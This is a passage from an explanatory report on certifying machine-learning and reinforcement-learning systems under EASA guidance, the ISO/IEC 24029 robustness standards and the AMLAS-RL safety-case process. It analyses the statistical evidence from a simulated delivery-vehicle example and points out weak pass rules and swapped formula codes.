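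In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) nevertheless asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", including robustness testing, performance monitoring and control over which version is in use. It suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones. The wall robot's manufacturer answers the first question in the last row of its table. Its answer to the second is weaker, because it excluded people and pushes instead of analysing them.

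Formal methods are welcome but optional. A joint report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, summarized on EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page, concludes that they can help meet several of the certification objectives in the 2024 guidance, including stability and robustness. The report doesn't recommend a particular method or tool. A private blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says the new draft aims for bounded and managed uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system.

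EASA's conference paper also sets out a principle for approving AI-based tools. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies everything it produces, but it should have approval if people rely on its output unchecked in a safety-related activity. The same reasoning would suit solvers. Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, so an applicant who submits a solver's proof should expect questions about the solver, and could answer some of them with a second proof from an unrelated tool.

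### What the ISO/IEC standards add

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The standard is voluntary, so its "shall" clauses bind only those who adopt it or whose contracts require it. One of these clauses covers stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes. It requires the engineer to define at least the input domain, the output space and the expected property, so "robust to noise" is not a sufficient claim. The property must hold throughout the domain, not only on a set of examples.

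The standard warns that a local guarantee, which holds around one sample input, does not extend to other samples. It also covers reachability, so it is relevant to whole runs as well as single decisions.

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion standard on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the tester to set the pass threshold before the assessment and to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. It also warns that sampling can miss the sequences of actions that lead an agent into a dangerous state.

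Its pass rule for targeted tests is too weak, though, because a system passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. By that rule alone, ten runs without a failure would meet a 1 percent limit, although they show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is at most 26 percent. The threshold should apply to the upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

### A safety case for a reinforcement learning agent

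The most detailed guidance written specifically for reinforcement learning comes from the University of York. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a process for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. AMLAS-RL adapts an earlier process for supervised learning from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021). The earlier process is offered "as guidance only", and neither is binding. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2025), which has co-authors from the US Army, presents another framework.

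AMLAS-RL has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The main change for reinforcement learning is in the data stage. An agent generates its own data by acting, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while building the agent, so they cannot tune the agent to it. Verification can use tests, formal methods or both. Imrie and colleagues encourage teams to attempt a formal model even if it proves unusable, because building one makes them examine the problem.

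They demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle.

| Evidence | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random tests | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
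| Verifiers' 500 random tests | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 runs | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues treat the first three rows as passes and the last as a failure of the first two requirements, so the team must revise its plans. The separate verification plan caught this failure, which the developers' tests had missed.

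However, the first three rows are weaker evidence than they look. With 95 percent confidence, 602 successes in 1,000 runs show only that the vehicle reaches its goal at least 57.6 percent of the time. At an observed rate of 60.4 percent, it would take about 40,000 runs to establish the required 60 percent. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, so an average of 15.94 doesn't show that the vehicle meets it, although an average of 23.48 shows that some missions exceed it. A success rate of 57.6 percent in 250 runs is too close to 60 percent to establish that the vehicle falls short of the required rate from those starting positions.

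The team could also exclude starting positions near the obstacle from the operating domain. That would be legitimate if operators can enforce the exclusion, but the vehicle could still drive into those positions later in a run.

The example also shows why a claim needs to state its requirement both in words and as a formula. Imrie and colleagues use the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but their printed formulas swap the two. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 percent of missions and to reach its goal in at most 10 percent. Comparing them with the written requirements reveals the mistake. The formula also clarifies the written collision requirement, which is that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This could mean that the vehicle avoids a collision only one time in ten, but the "≤ 0.1" in the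 formula shows that 0.1 is the upper limit on the probability of a collision.
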